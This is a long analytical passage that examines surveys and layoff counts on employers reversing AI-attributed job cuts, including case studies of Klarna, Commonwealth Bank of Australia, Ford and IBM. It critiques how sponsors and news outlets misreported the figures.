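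The cost figures support this. Careerminds asked whether bringing roles back had cost more than the cuts had saved. It had for 30.9% of organisations, while 42.37% broke even and 26.69% had a net saving. No whole number of people out of 600 gives 42.37%, but the percentages fit 472 respondents, with 146 losing money, 200 breaking even and 126 saving money.

The three groups together account for all 472, so every respondent with AI layoffs seems to have said what it cost to bring roles back. Either nearly all of these organisations had restored at least one role, or the question had no answer option for those that had restored none. The second seems more likely, and if so, some respondents were guessing about costs their organisations never had.

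Careerminds asked what share of the cut roles each company had restored, which Robert Half and Orgvue did not report. If every company restored the smallest share consistent with its answer, the average company restored about 26% of the roles it cut. If every company restored the largest share, the average is about 60%. Forrester's forecast that half of AI-attributed layoffs would be reversed falls inside that range. The average counts every company equally, regardless of how many jobs it cut, so it does not give the share of all the lost jobs that came back.

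Adding the two published groups shows that 68.3% of organisations had restored at least a quarter of the roles. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reported this as "two in three employers" already rehiring "laid off staff". The share is right for employers that cut jobs because of AI, but Careerminds counted restored roles, not returning workers. The Washington Times (2026) also treated restored roles as rehired workers when it wrote that employers had rehired more than half "of those fired because of AI".

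Careerminds stressed how quickly the rehiring happened. About 52% of HR leaders said their organisation had rehired within six months, a further 17.8% within three months, and only 2.1% after more than a year. Reversals may well be quick, but this survey would have made them look quick in any case, because it covered people who had made layoffs in the last 12 months. An organisation that dismissed staff in June 2025 and will refill the posts in autumn 2026 would appear in the February results as one that had not rehired, rather than as a slow rehirer. The 2.1% must have been thinking of earlier layoffs.

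Careerminds overstated its financial result in the heading above its cost figures, where it wrote that 75% of organisations "found AI redundancies cost more than they saved". In its own figures, the share is 30.9%. The heading is roughly right only if it also counts the 42.37% that broke even, which brings the total to 73%. The Washington Times made a different mistake, reporting the third of employers that lost money as a third of those that had rehired more than half of the roles. Careerminds notes that its figures leave out lost productivity, low morale and lost knowledge, so the true costs could be higher than respondents estimated.

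Careerminds found similar reasons for disappointment to Robert Half. The most common complaint, from 54.6% of respondents, was that AI needed more human oversight than they had anticipated. About a third said the organisation had lost critical skills with the dismissed employees, and 28.1% said the remaining staff could not fill the gap. According to HRD, only a little over 20% said the AI tools had underperformed or failed to deliver. Many of these organisations apparently had software that worked reasonably well but needed checking by people they had not planned or paid for.

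Careerminds also asked whether the dismissals could have been avoided. Just over half of the respondents thought up to a quarter of the roles could have been moved elsewhere in the organisation with the right support, and another 28.3% put the share between 26% and 50%. Yet 55.1% said nobody had formally discussed retraining or redeployment. This would explain some of the rehiring even if AI had not failed, because an organisation that dismisses a clerk without asking where else that person could work may advertise a similar job a few months later.

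### Whether nine in ten regret the layoffs

Careerminds asked HR leaders whether they would handle AI-driven layoffs differently, and nine in ten said they would. The CPA Practice Advisor article reports this result, but its headline is that nine in ten regret the layoffs. The nine in ten are made up of the 41.2% who would definitely approach the redundancies differently and the half who wanted only selective changes. The other 8.4% would do the same again.

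Very few managers would repeat a big project without changing anything, so the question was almost certain to produce a large number. The nine in ten would include any HR leader who would have cut more jobs. Careerminds used the word "regret" before the press did, introducing the result with the words "the regret is hard to ignore".

Another question in the survey, on whether replacing roles with automation had met expectations, gives a better measure of regret. One in eight organisations (12.3%) said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. About two-thirds said automation had successfully replaced some of the roles but not all. If regret means wishing the layoffs had not happened, 12.3% is probably closer to the true share than 90%, although some of the 41.2% who would definitely act differently may feel that way too.

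The wording of Orgvue's 2025 survey has the same problem. Vitreous World, a research company, surveyed 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries and territories for Orgvue in February and March of that year. The survey covered only large organisations, with at least 2,000 staff in North America, Britain and Ireland and at least 500 in Australia and parts of Asia. Of the leaders surveyed, 39% (about 454) had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group (about 250) admitted to wrong decisions "about those redundancies".

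Leaders can believe that redundancies were necessary and still admit to wrong decisions about them, such as choosing the wrong people, moving too early or paying too little compensation. HR Reporter missed this distinction when it wrote that 55% "said it was the wrong decision". HR Dive was closer to the original in reporting that leaders had admitted making "the wrong decisions about it". Orgvue's own headline gives the figure as "55% of businesses" without identifying the group from which the percentage was calculated.

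Orgvue did not report in that release whether anyone had been hired back, so this survey is not a source for the claim that a third of employers reversed their cuts. A quarter of the leaders did not know which roles could benefit most from AI, and 30% did not know which were most at risk from automation. A company that doesn't know these things could easily dismiss people whose work AI can't do, which might explain any reversals.

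Orgvue's later US survey does measure rehiring. Watermelon Research, another research company, carried it out with Orgvue over two weeks in September 2025, and Orgvue published it the following March. Orgvue did not say how many of the 300 managers worked for organisations that had made redundancies to save money through AI. If the share was 39%, as in the 2025 survey of leaders, there would be 117 such organisations, about 37 of which had rehired. The margin of error would then be between eight and nine points, so the true share that rehired could be from under a quarter to about 40%. Some respondents were junior HR managers, who may have seen the hiring but not known the reasons for it.

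### Whether Forrester's 55% is a separate finding

Many articles on rehiring also report that 55% of employers regret laying off workers because of AI, and credit the figure to Forrester. ITPro applied it to companies "that cut staff in favor of automation" and attributed it to Forrester's report on the future of work. In March 2026, The Washington Times called it a recent Forrester estimate, and in August The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* still credited it to Forrester.

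Forrester's number and its base are the same as Orgvue's. Orgvue published its 55% in April 2025, about six months before Forrester's predictions came out. Analyst firms often support a prediction with other people's surveys, and Forrester probably took Orgvue's figure and reworded "wrong decisions about those redundancies" as "regret".

It is not certain. Forrester sells the full report to clients, and its public blog post about the predictions contains no regret figure, sample size or survey question. Forrester also does surveys of its own. ITPro mentions one in which 57% of respondents expected AI to increase employment, and the same survey could have included a question on regret. ITPro certainly took the two for separate findings, since it wrote that Forrester's study "isn't the only research" to show regret and then offered Orgvue's result as the second example. (It also described Orgvue's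 leaders as British, when they came from several countries.)

The two are best counted as one finding until Forrester names a sample, because an article that cites both may be citing the same 250 or so leaders twice.

### How far the surveys can be trusted

All of these figures come from respondents describing their own organisations, and nobody compared the answers with payroll records. Such a comparison may matter. In *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026), Orgvue examined the annual reports that large US companies must file and concluded that AI had contributed to fewer than 10% of corporate restructures. In its own survey a year earlier, 39% of leaders said they had made people redundant because of AI. The first figure counts restructures and the second counts leaders, and one company can restructure several times but blame AI only once. Still,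 the gap is wide, and companies are usually more careful in a legal filing than in an anonymous questionnaire.

The surveys also differ on how often AI was the cause. Nearly four-fifths of Careerminds' respondents blamed technology for their layoffs. In Orgvue's US survey a few months earlier, 43% of organisations gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave company restructuring, leaving about a quarter for all other reasons, including AI. Orgvue asked for the main reason, while Careerminds apparently asked only whether technology had been a reason, which may explain much of the difference. Many of the "AI-led layoffs" in the Careerminds survey could therefore have had a bigger cause than AI.

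Robert Half and Orgvue count an employer as having reversed its cuts whether it restored one role or all of them. This matters more if the original cuts were small. Gartner analyst Poitevin told Fortune that layoffs related to AI looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". An employer that cut four posts would count as having reversed its cuts after a single hire. The rate for individual people is much lower. In personnel records reported by Axios, about 5.3% of employees laid off for any reason returned to their former employer.

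There are also problems with how the surveys' sponsors, Robert Half, Careerminds and Orgvue, summarised the results. "3 in 10 employers" probably should have been 3 in 10 of those that had cut positions, "55% of businesses" should have been 21%, and "75% of organizations" should have been 31%. Each error makes AI layoffs look less successful, or reversals more common, than the survey found, and each helps to sell recruitment or planning. Nothing suggests that the sponsors altered any answers, and outside research companies conducted the surveys for Robert Half and Orgvue.

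Even so, it would be a mistake to dismiss the surveys. They drew on separate samples in several countries and questioned different kinds of people, from hiring managers to senior executives. Respondents had little reason to invent reversals, because reporting one usually means admitting that the employer, and perhaps the respondent personally, made an expensive mistake. Any bias from this should lower the figures. The sponsors' interests differ as well. Careerminds earns money when companies dismiss people, so it has less to gain than a staffing firm from showing that dismissals go wrong, although it also sells software for planning them. The complaints were similar too, with oversight ranking first in the Careerminds survey, tied for first in Canada and close to the top in the US.

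The agreement on "a third" is weaker evidence than it looks. Robert Half presumably asked the same questions in the United States and Canada, so its two results are closer to one survey in two countries than to two independent surveys. The thirds in the Careerminds survey measure something else. Robert Half's 32% is comparable to the share of organisations in the Careerminds survey that restored any roles at all, which must be at least 68%, more than twice as high.

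Part of that gap may arise because HR staff see hiring across the whole organisation, and so know of more reversals than a hiring manager, who may see only one department. The gap would also narrow if the broader reading of Robert Half's result were correct. If 28% of all managers had cut and restored positions, and 39% had cut them, as in Orgvue's survey of leaders, then about 72% of those who cut would have restored some, close to the Careerminds figure. The share of employers that cut jobs because of AI and have since refilled at least one could therefore be a third or well over two-thirds, depending on the wording of a survey question that Robert Half has not published.

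## How many job cuts has AI caused?

Nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated, so even an exact reversal rate would not show how many had come back. The closest thing to a count is the monthly tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. According to *GAGI* (2026), a paper proposing a new index of national welfare, it is the only long-running series on US layoffs that employers attribute to AI. The tally reached 214,218 announced cuts since 2023 by the end of November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The number of cuts AI actually caused could be much lower or much higher.

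### How Challenger counts AI cuts

Challenger's researchers track layoffs through sources such as public statements and government filings, HR Dive reported in 2025. They add up the jobs employers plan to cut and sort them by the reason each employer gives. AI has been on the list of reasons since 2023, alongside closings, lost contracts, bankruptcy and bird flu.

The totals for the separate reasons add up to the total for all cuts, so each job cut is counted under only one reason, even though employers often give several. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs partly because of AI and partly to save money, each of those jobs is counted either fully as an AI cut or not at all.

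The 2025 figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), and the January–May 2026 figures come from the firm's *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026).

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January to May 2026 | 87,714 | 397,755 | 22% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
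| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The rise in AI's share of job cuts exaggerates how fast AI cuts grew. Employers attributed 2.6 times as many cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, but AI's share of all cuts rose more than fourfold because the total fell by 41%. The 2025 total was unusually high because it included 293,753 cuts from DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Without those cuts, AI's share for 2025 would have been 6%.

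The monthly numbers also vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for 142 cuts in December 2025, a record 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. A few large employers can sharply raise or lower a month's total, so a single month's share, such as the 40% for May, is a poor guide to the year.

### What the count misses

In the first half of 2025, Challenger found that employers explicitly attributed only 75 job cuts to AI, compared with 20,000 to technology more broadly. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that he suspected employers were labeling some AI cuts as a "technological update", and that some companies "don't want press on it".

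In 2025, Challenger also recorded 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Adding these to the 54,836 attributed to AI would bring the year's total to about 75,000, or 6.2% of all cuts. From January to May 2026, the same category, now labelled "automation", contained only 1,353 cuts, so part of the growth in AI cuts may come from the change of label. The monthly average of cuts attributed to AI alone was 3.8 times as high in early 2026 as in 2025. With the technology category included, it was still 2.8 times as high.

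CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that Challenger's report also leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a long period. Most layoffs in the United States never appear in the report. Gallup quotes the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, while Challenger counted 60,620 announced cuts that month, about 3% as many. Employers attributed 15,341 of the announced cuts to AI. If AI had also caused 1% of the layoffs that Challenger didn't count, the true number would have been more than double that.

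The count also excludes jobs that a company would have created without AI. If an employer grows by a fifth and uses software instead of hiring, the count doesn't change.

### What the count overstates

Challenger counts the job cuts that employers plan. CME Group notes that some of these cuts never take place, and that others may only remove openings that were unfilled or planned. The count also combines layoffs with attrition, and cuts due next week with cuts due years from now. Procter & Gamble's November announcement, for example, sets a target for 2030. WPXI overlooked these limits in June, when it reported the plans as completed cuts and the stated reasons as causes.

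The AI category also includes cuts made to pay for AI, as Andy Challenger has acknowledged. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), he said AI was actually replacing workers at technology companies, where it can take over coding, while other industries were still testing what it could do. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements by US public companies over five years. In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (2026), Ma wrote that AI-related job cuts became more frequent as companies announced AI investments more often, and that some companies laid people off before investing, to free up the money.

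Deciding which cuts to attribute to AI takes judgement. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists large cuts from the first quarter of 2026 by Oracle (about 30,000 jobs), Amazon (16,000), Dell (11,000), Block (4,000) and Meta (more than 2,000). According to the paper, almost all of these companies gave restructuring around AI as their main reason. The cuts total about 63,000, but Challenger recorded only 27,645 AI cuts for the whole quarter. Part of the gap arose because Oracle had not released a total when Challenger published its March report. But the other four companies' cuts still total about 33,000, so Challenger must have attributed some of them to other reasons or left them out.

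### The evidence for AI washing

AI washing would also make the count too high. The most quoted evidence of AI washing is a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a website that helps people write résumés. The press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026), reported that 59% admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining hiring freezes or layoffs, because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints.

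This admission is weaker than it sounds. According to the business association NJBIA, the 59% consists of 17% who said emphasising AI was exactly what their company did and 42% who said it was somewhat true. A company can also emphasise AI without lying, for example if it cuts 500 jobs because sales are down and expects a chatbot to cover a tenth of the work. The question covered hiring freezes as well as layoffs, and hiring managers don't usually write their company's announcements. So the survey doesn't show that 59% of AI-attributed cuts had nothing to do with AI.

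In the same survey, only 9% of the managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles at their company, while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires and another 45% saw little or no effect. Yet AI was the most common reason given for layoffs, at 44%, just ahead of restructuring and budget constraints. If the 44% is a share of the 55% of companies that expected layoffs, about 24% of all the companies linked planned cuts to AI, nearly three times the 9% where it had fully replaced any roles. Some of those employers may have needed fewer people because AI did part of each job. Others were probably counting on AI to do work it had not yet done.

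Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that in many layoff announcements the headline blames AI, but the text says the company *expects* AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said, adding that companies say this because they think investors want to hear it.

Blaming layoffs on AI may not please investors. Ma and his colleagues found that the average share-price return in response to these layoffs was close to zero, and that the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. Block's shares did jump, and a few memorable cases like that might be enough to persuade other executives to try the same explanation. But many employers still blame the economy, which suggests that AI isn't always the more flattering excuse. Market and economic conditions were the top stated reason for job cuts in September, October and November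 2026, ahead of AI.

Gartner said that the economy, and not automation alone, influenced most recent cuts. This is limited evidence of AI washing, because a cut can have both causes and Gartner gave no figures. Gartner talks to many employers, so its informed opinion has some value, but it doesn't show how much of Challenger's total is AI washing.

The evidence shows that some employers exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs, and Andy Challenger's 2025 remarks suggest that others have hidden it. Nobody has measured either group well enough to correct the figure of 214,218.

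### What companies say happened

Employer surveys about workforce changes avoid the problem of public announcements, but they still rely on employers' opinions about the cause. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisation over the next year. A year later, only 14% of respondents said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*.

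Respondents in 2026 predicted larger cuts than those in 2025 had. For the coming year, 39% expected AI to reduce headcount, 43% expected little or no change and 10% expected an increase. If they are as wrong as the 2025 respondents were, about 17% will report a reduction in 2027. The error need not stay the same size, since AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, but the record is a reason to treat announced plans with caution.

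McKinsey's figures are shares of respondents, not of jobs, but they help show how many employers the "third" from the reversal surveys might represent. If 14% of employers cut staff because of AI and 32% of those later restored some of the roles, as in Robert Half's US survey, about 4.5% of all employers would have reversed a cut. This estimate is rough because the two surveys questioned different people, but it shows that the headlines may be describing a small group of employers.

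According to Ma, an Atlanta Federal Reserve study found that about 90% of executives believed AI had not yet boosted productivity at their companies. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) quotes a similar figure of over 80% from the National Bureau of Economic Research. If a company replaces a tenth of its staff with AI and output stays the same, output per worker rises by about 11%. AI is therefore unlikely to have replaced many workers at companies whose executives see no gain in productivity.

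That doesn't rule out large cuts at the remaining tenth of companies, which could have made most of the real replacements, especially if those companies are big. A tenth is not far from McKinsey's 14%. Executives may also fail to notice small gains, or may be comparing their results with the very large gains they had hoped for.

### What employment data show

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the effect should eventually appear in employment figures, whatever employers say. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, wrote in a statement about mass replacement, "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the labor data" (quoted in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

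The national totals are consistent with that, but they are too coarse to be strong evidence for it. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers hired 5.5 million people in March alone, so the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI over 11 months would be nearly invisible in the totals even if all of them were real.

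Studies of particular groups of workers do find losses. Economists usually compare employment in occupations that are more and less "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do more or fewer of their tasks. According to *GAGI*, Atkinson and Yamco found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% between November 2022 and December 2025. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites a Yale Insights article that reports a fall of up to 16% in early-career employment in exposed roles and a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find jobs.

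These effects are much bigger than the national figures suggest, and they don't depend on employers' press releases. It is harder to tell whether AI caused them. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, technology companies were also recovering from a hiring boom. Challenger blamed the industry's job losses in 2025 on both AI and earlier over-hiring. Because technology companies employ many people in exposed occupations such as programming, a slump in that industry would hurt young workers in exposed jobs even if AI did nothing. Comparisons within the same company or industry would deal with part of this problem. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* concludes that a more definitive assessment would need data on job postings and on how people move between jobs.

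Atkinson and Yamco traced the fall to young people finding it harder to get hired, not to layoffs of people already in work. The Yale article described a similar "big freeze", in which companies shrink by not replacing people who leave. If that is right, most of AI's effect on employment so far may be missing from both Challenger's count and the surveys of reversals, because a graduate who never got a first job can't be counted as laid off or rehired.

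The number of workers who lost their jobs because AI could do the work is probably small compared with ordinary layoffs. The number of jobs that employers never offered because of AI may be larger, and reversing layoffs would not restore those jobs.

### How the cause changes the meaning of a reversal

A reversal rate is very hard to interpret when it mixes real AI cuts with cost cuts blamed on AI. Suppose 100 companies blame AI for job cuts. AI had taken over work at 40 of them, and the other 60 were short of money. If 33 of the 100 later rehire, the 33% rate doesn't show how many of the 33 came from each group.

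| Companies that rehired | Of the 60 short of money | Of the 40 where AI took over work | Reversal rate where AI took over work |
|---|---|---|---|
| If sales recover | 27 | 6 | 15% |
| If sales stay weak | 5 | 28 | 70% |

A survey would report 33% in both cases. In the top row, AI mostly kept doing the work, and the rehiring came from companies whose customers returned. In the bottom row, most of the companies that had relied on AI rehired people to do the work. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing why each company made its cuts.

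A general upturn is unlikely to explain the rehiring that the surveys had found by June 2026. US employers announced 80,472 planned hires from January to May, almost the same as the 79,741 a year earlier, and Challenger described hiring announcements as historically low. Particular companies may still have recovered, and 38% of the Canadian managers who answered Robert Half's question about restored roles mentioned higher demand. Planned hiring then rose, and by November it was 36% above the 2025 level, but about 72% of it was seasonal.

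Two-thirds of the AI-attributed cuts that employers have announced since 2023 came in 2026. Orgvue and Careerminds had finished their surveys by the end of February, so their reversal rates mostly describe the smaller number of earlier cuts. The rate for the 2026 cuts could be lower, because AI is more capable and employers have had a chance to learn from other companies' mistakes, or higher, if more employers are naming AI because others do.

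National hiring figures won't show whether AI failed at the work either. US employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts. To restore all of those jobs, they would need to hire about 4% as many people as they hired in March 2026 alone, so the rehiring would be hard to see in national totals. The evidence has to come from individual companies.

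## Which companies reversed AI cuts, and what did they restore?

Articles about the AI boomerang repeatedly cite the payments company Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the carmaker Ford and the technology company IBM. Only Commonwealth Bank clearly reversed an AI cut in full, and it did so before the workers had left. Klarna began recruiting service workers again, but its AI kept taking on more of the work. Ford brought in experienced engineers after automated quality checks disappointed it, although AI was probably not the reason it lacked those engineers. IBM kept its AI cut and hired people mainly for other jobs.

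### Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In February 2024 it published results for an AI customer service chat assistant built with OpenAI. Klarna (2024) reported that in its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time service workers. Customers rated it about as highly as human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna estimated that the assistant would improve its profit by $40 million that year.

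The 700 figure is an estimate of work, not a count of people who lost their jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant had made Klarna's hiring less favorable to everyone except engineers. Klarna could therefore have shrunk through attrition rather than layoffs.

Klarna's figures also suggest that the assistant took on the easier work. If 700 people each work 160 hours a month, they have just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. The old average was 11 minutes, so each worker would have had to handle nearly four chats at once. More likely, many of the conversations were short and simple. People still handled the remaining third of the chats, about 1.15 million a month.

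In 2025, Klarna began recruiting service workers again, though it kept its chatbot. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg News that the company had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs, Bussewitz reported. Few chief executives have admitted as much in public.

The new jobs came on different terms. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Siemiatkowski said in mid-2025 that people would provide a "VIP service" while AI handled the easy questions. Klarna was also testing a system similar to Uber's, in which people log in to work on demand. It recruited them from its own customers, who already knew the product. Someone who had lost a full-time service job at Klarna might therefore have found only irregular work there. The test may also have involved very few people, so it is weak evidence that Klarna restored much of what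 it had cut.

Meanwhile, the assistant's share of the work grew. Sacra reports that by early 2026 it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time service workers, over a fifth more than Klarna claimed at launch. Klarna's headcount kept falling, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 2,900 in autumn 2025 by the company's own count, mostly through attrition. Headcount is an imperfect measure of customer service staffing because it covers every department and excludes contractors' employees. Still, Klarna probably would not have kept shrinking if it had restored most of the lost jobs.

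### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiry phone line. A spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) said the bank's investment in AI was making it easier and faster for customers to get help. The bot was meant to handle simple queries.

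Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. In August the union took the bank to Australia's workplace relations tribunal, complaining that the bank was not being open about the number of calls.

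Even the bank's own figure hardly seems to justify the cut. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week put in about 1,700 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each call took around 50 minutes. If a call took ten minutes, the bot would have saved about 330 hours a week, or the work of nine people. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, or had other reasons to think it employed too many people. But the bot was probably not yet doing the work of 45 people when the bank decided to cut their jobs.

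On 21 August, the bank reversed the decision. It said in a statement, quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the workers and let them stay in their roles, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. The statement is vague about what the bank had overlooked. Chalmers, in *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'*, linked the reversal to rising call volumes, which would support the union's account.

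The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, went further and accused the bank of "using AI as a cover for slashing secure jobs", according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The bank's admitted error doesn't prove this accusation of AI washing, because managers who sincerely believed the bot would work could have made the same mistake. Angrisano also pointed out that the 45 workers had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills, so even a full reversal did not undo all the harm.

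The public probably knows about this case largely because of the union. Its members could see how busy the phones were, and it could challenge the bank's numbers at a tribunal. Otherwise, the bank might have gone ahead with the cut and later refilled some of the jobs without announcing it.

Commonwealth Bank made the clearest reversal of the four, but it is an odd example of rehiring because the workers could stay in their jobs. It is closer to Gartner's June 2025 forecast, that many companies would abandon plans to cut service staff, than to the February 2026 forecast that they would rehire. The reversal also covered only the 45 roles the bank had linked to the voice bot, half of the 90 it had planned to cut. The bank apologised for misjudging how many people it needed, but not for using the bot.

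### Ford

Ford's case began with defective cars, not a job cut. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* quotes two Ford executives who explained in June 2026 what they thought had gone wrong. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said that Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that Ford had mistakenly thought it could feed its design requirements into AI and get a high-quality product.

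Over three years, Ford added about 350 experienced engineers, whom it calls "gray beards". They run mandatory weekly reviews to look for weaknesses in designs before they reach the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools that had disappointed the company. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It’s Paying To Get That Experience Back* reports that one of these specialists, Samuel Matt, and his team discovered during testing, before the launch of a new version of the Explorer, that part of its manual tailgate closure did not work.

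#### How many were former employees?

Accounts differ on where Ford's 350 specialists came from. TTNews reported that many were former employees and that others came from suppliers. In a statement printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", a phrase that does not mention former employees. Carscoops mentions promotions as well as people hired from suppliers and other carmakers. None of these accounts gives the number of former employees.

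Ford (2026) wrote in an article about its quality record that it had hired "roughly 300 veteran engineers". If 300 came from outside and the total was 350, Ford would have promoted about 50. But it may have rounded the two figures differently or counted at different times. The number of returning workers could be anywhere from a few dozen to most of the 300, and the people Ford promoted had never left.

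#### Did AI cost them their jobs?

There is little evidence that engineers left Ford because of AI. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), Poon said experienced people left before they could pass on what they knew to the automated systems, but he was vague about why they left. The article adds that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried positions since 2020, as part of a wider contraction among Detroit's carmakers.

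Carscoops traces the lost expertise further back, to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The reasons Ford gave at the time did not involve AI. According to PBS's *Ford is cutting 7,000 white-collar jobs* (2019), the company wanted to remove bureaucracy, have more workers report to each manager and save about $600 million a year.

Ford may still have let some engineers go later, or decided not to replace them, because it trusted its automated systems. Galhotra's remark about relying on those systems "more and more" is consistent with that. But no Ford executive quoted in these reports named AI as a reason for cutting the engineers' jobs, so the case does not meet the definition of an AI-attributed job cut. Most likely, Ford lost experienced people mainly through ordinary cost-cutting, expected automation to make up for the loss, and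 then had to hire experienced people again.

#### What AI still does at Ford

Ford kept using AI when it added the engineers. A spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI, combined with the expertise of the company's teams, had been "an important part of our quality gains". One system, according to Rogelberg, uses ordinary smartphones as cameras to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. When it finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who can correct the part before it moves on. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants. It has also added over 100,000 automated software tests that use AI, according to The Next Web, along with a 40-person team to check software quality.

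Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands to first in the 2026 survey by the research firm J.D. Power, which measures the problems that owners report in the first 90 days. In its own article, Ford credits many changes for the improvement. It reorganised its engineering and manufacturing in 2023, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, and began working with suppliers earlier in the design of a car. It added both people and AI during the same years, so the ranking doesn't show how much either contributed. Ford also still had the most recalls of any US carmaker in 2026. Galhotra said this was because recalls lag behind quality, which is plausible because they often involve cars built years earlier.

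Rosenholtz argued that Ford brought the engineers back only temporarily, to train their own replacements. Training the AI tools is part of their job, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. But Ford has not said that the jobs are temporary, and much of the work it describes, such as design reviews and mentoring, would be useful no matter how good the tools became.

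### IBM

IBM appears on lists of reversals because it replaced some HR staff with AI and later announced a large increase in hiring. However, the HR cuts and the new hiring had different reasons and mostly involved different kinds of work.

According to People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency*, IBM laid off around 8,000 people in 2023, most of them in HR, and then "quietly" rehired to fill the gaps. The 8,000 figure almost certainly comes from a forecast. In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in an interview published by Fortune (2023) that he could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30% of about 26,000 back-office roles, or about 7,800 jobs, over five years. An IBM spokesperson said that part of the reduction would come from attrition. CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs* reports that IBM also denied having a "blanket" pause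 on hiring.

IBM later confirmed a far smaller cut. In May 2025, Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced the work of "a couple hundred" HR employees, according to Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*. Two hundred jobs would be under 3% of the 7,800. SHRM, an association for HR professionals, noted that IBM did not say when it had made the reductions.

#### What the HR assistant does

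IBM employees use the company's HR assistant, AskHR, to request vacation or employment verification letters, and managers use it to start employee transfers. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* reports that AskHR handles 94% of common questions without passing them to a person. IBM also says AskHR contributed to a 40% reduction in the HR department's operating costs over four years.

Shortly after launching AskHR, IBM told all of its 21,000 first-line managers that they would no longer have a dedicated HR partner. Without one, managers have little choice but to use the assistant, so its reported 99% adoption rate among managers doesn't show that they prefer it. IBM sells similar assistants to other companies, which gives it a reason to present AskHR as a success.

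Even with a containment rate of 94%, AskHR leaves a lot of work for people. It had more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024. If the rate applied to all of them, people would still have handled about 690,000, or nearly 1,900 a day. The true number is uncertain because the 94% covers only common questions and one employee's problem may take several interactions. But the remaining work helps explain why IBM still employs junior HR staff.

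#### What IBM is hiring for

In February 2026, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, across a wide range of departments. Constantz reported in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that the company would not give hiring numbers.

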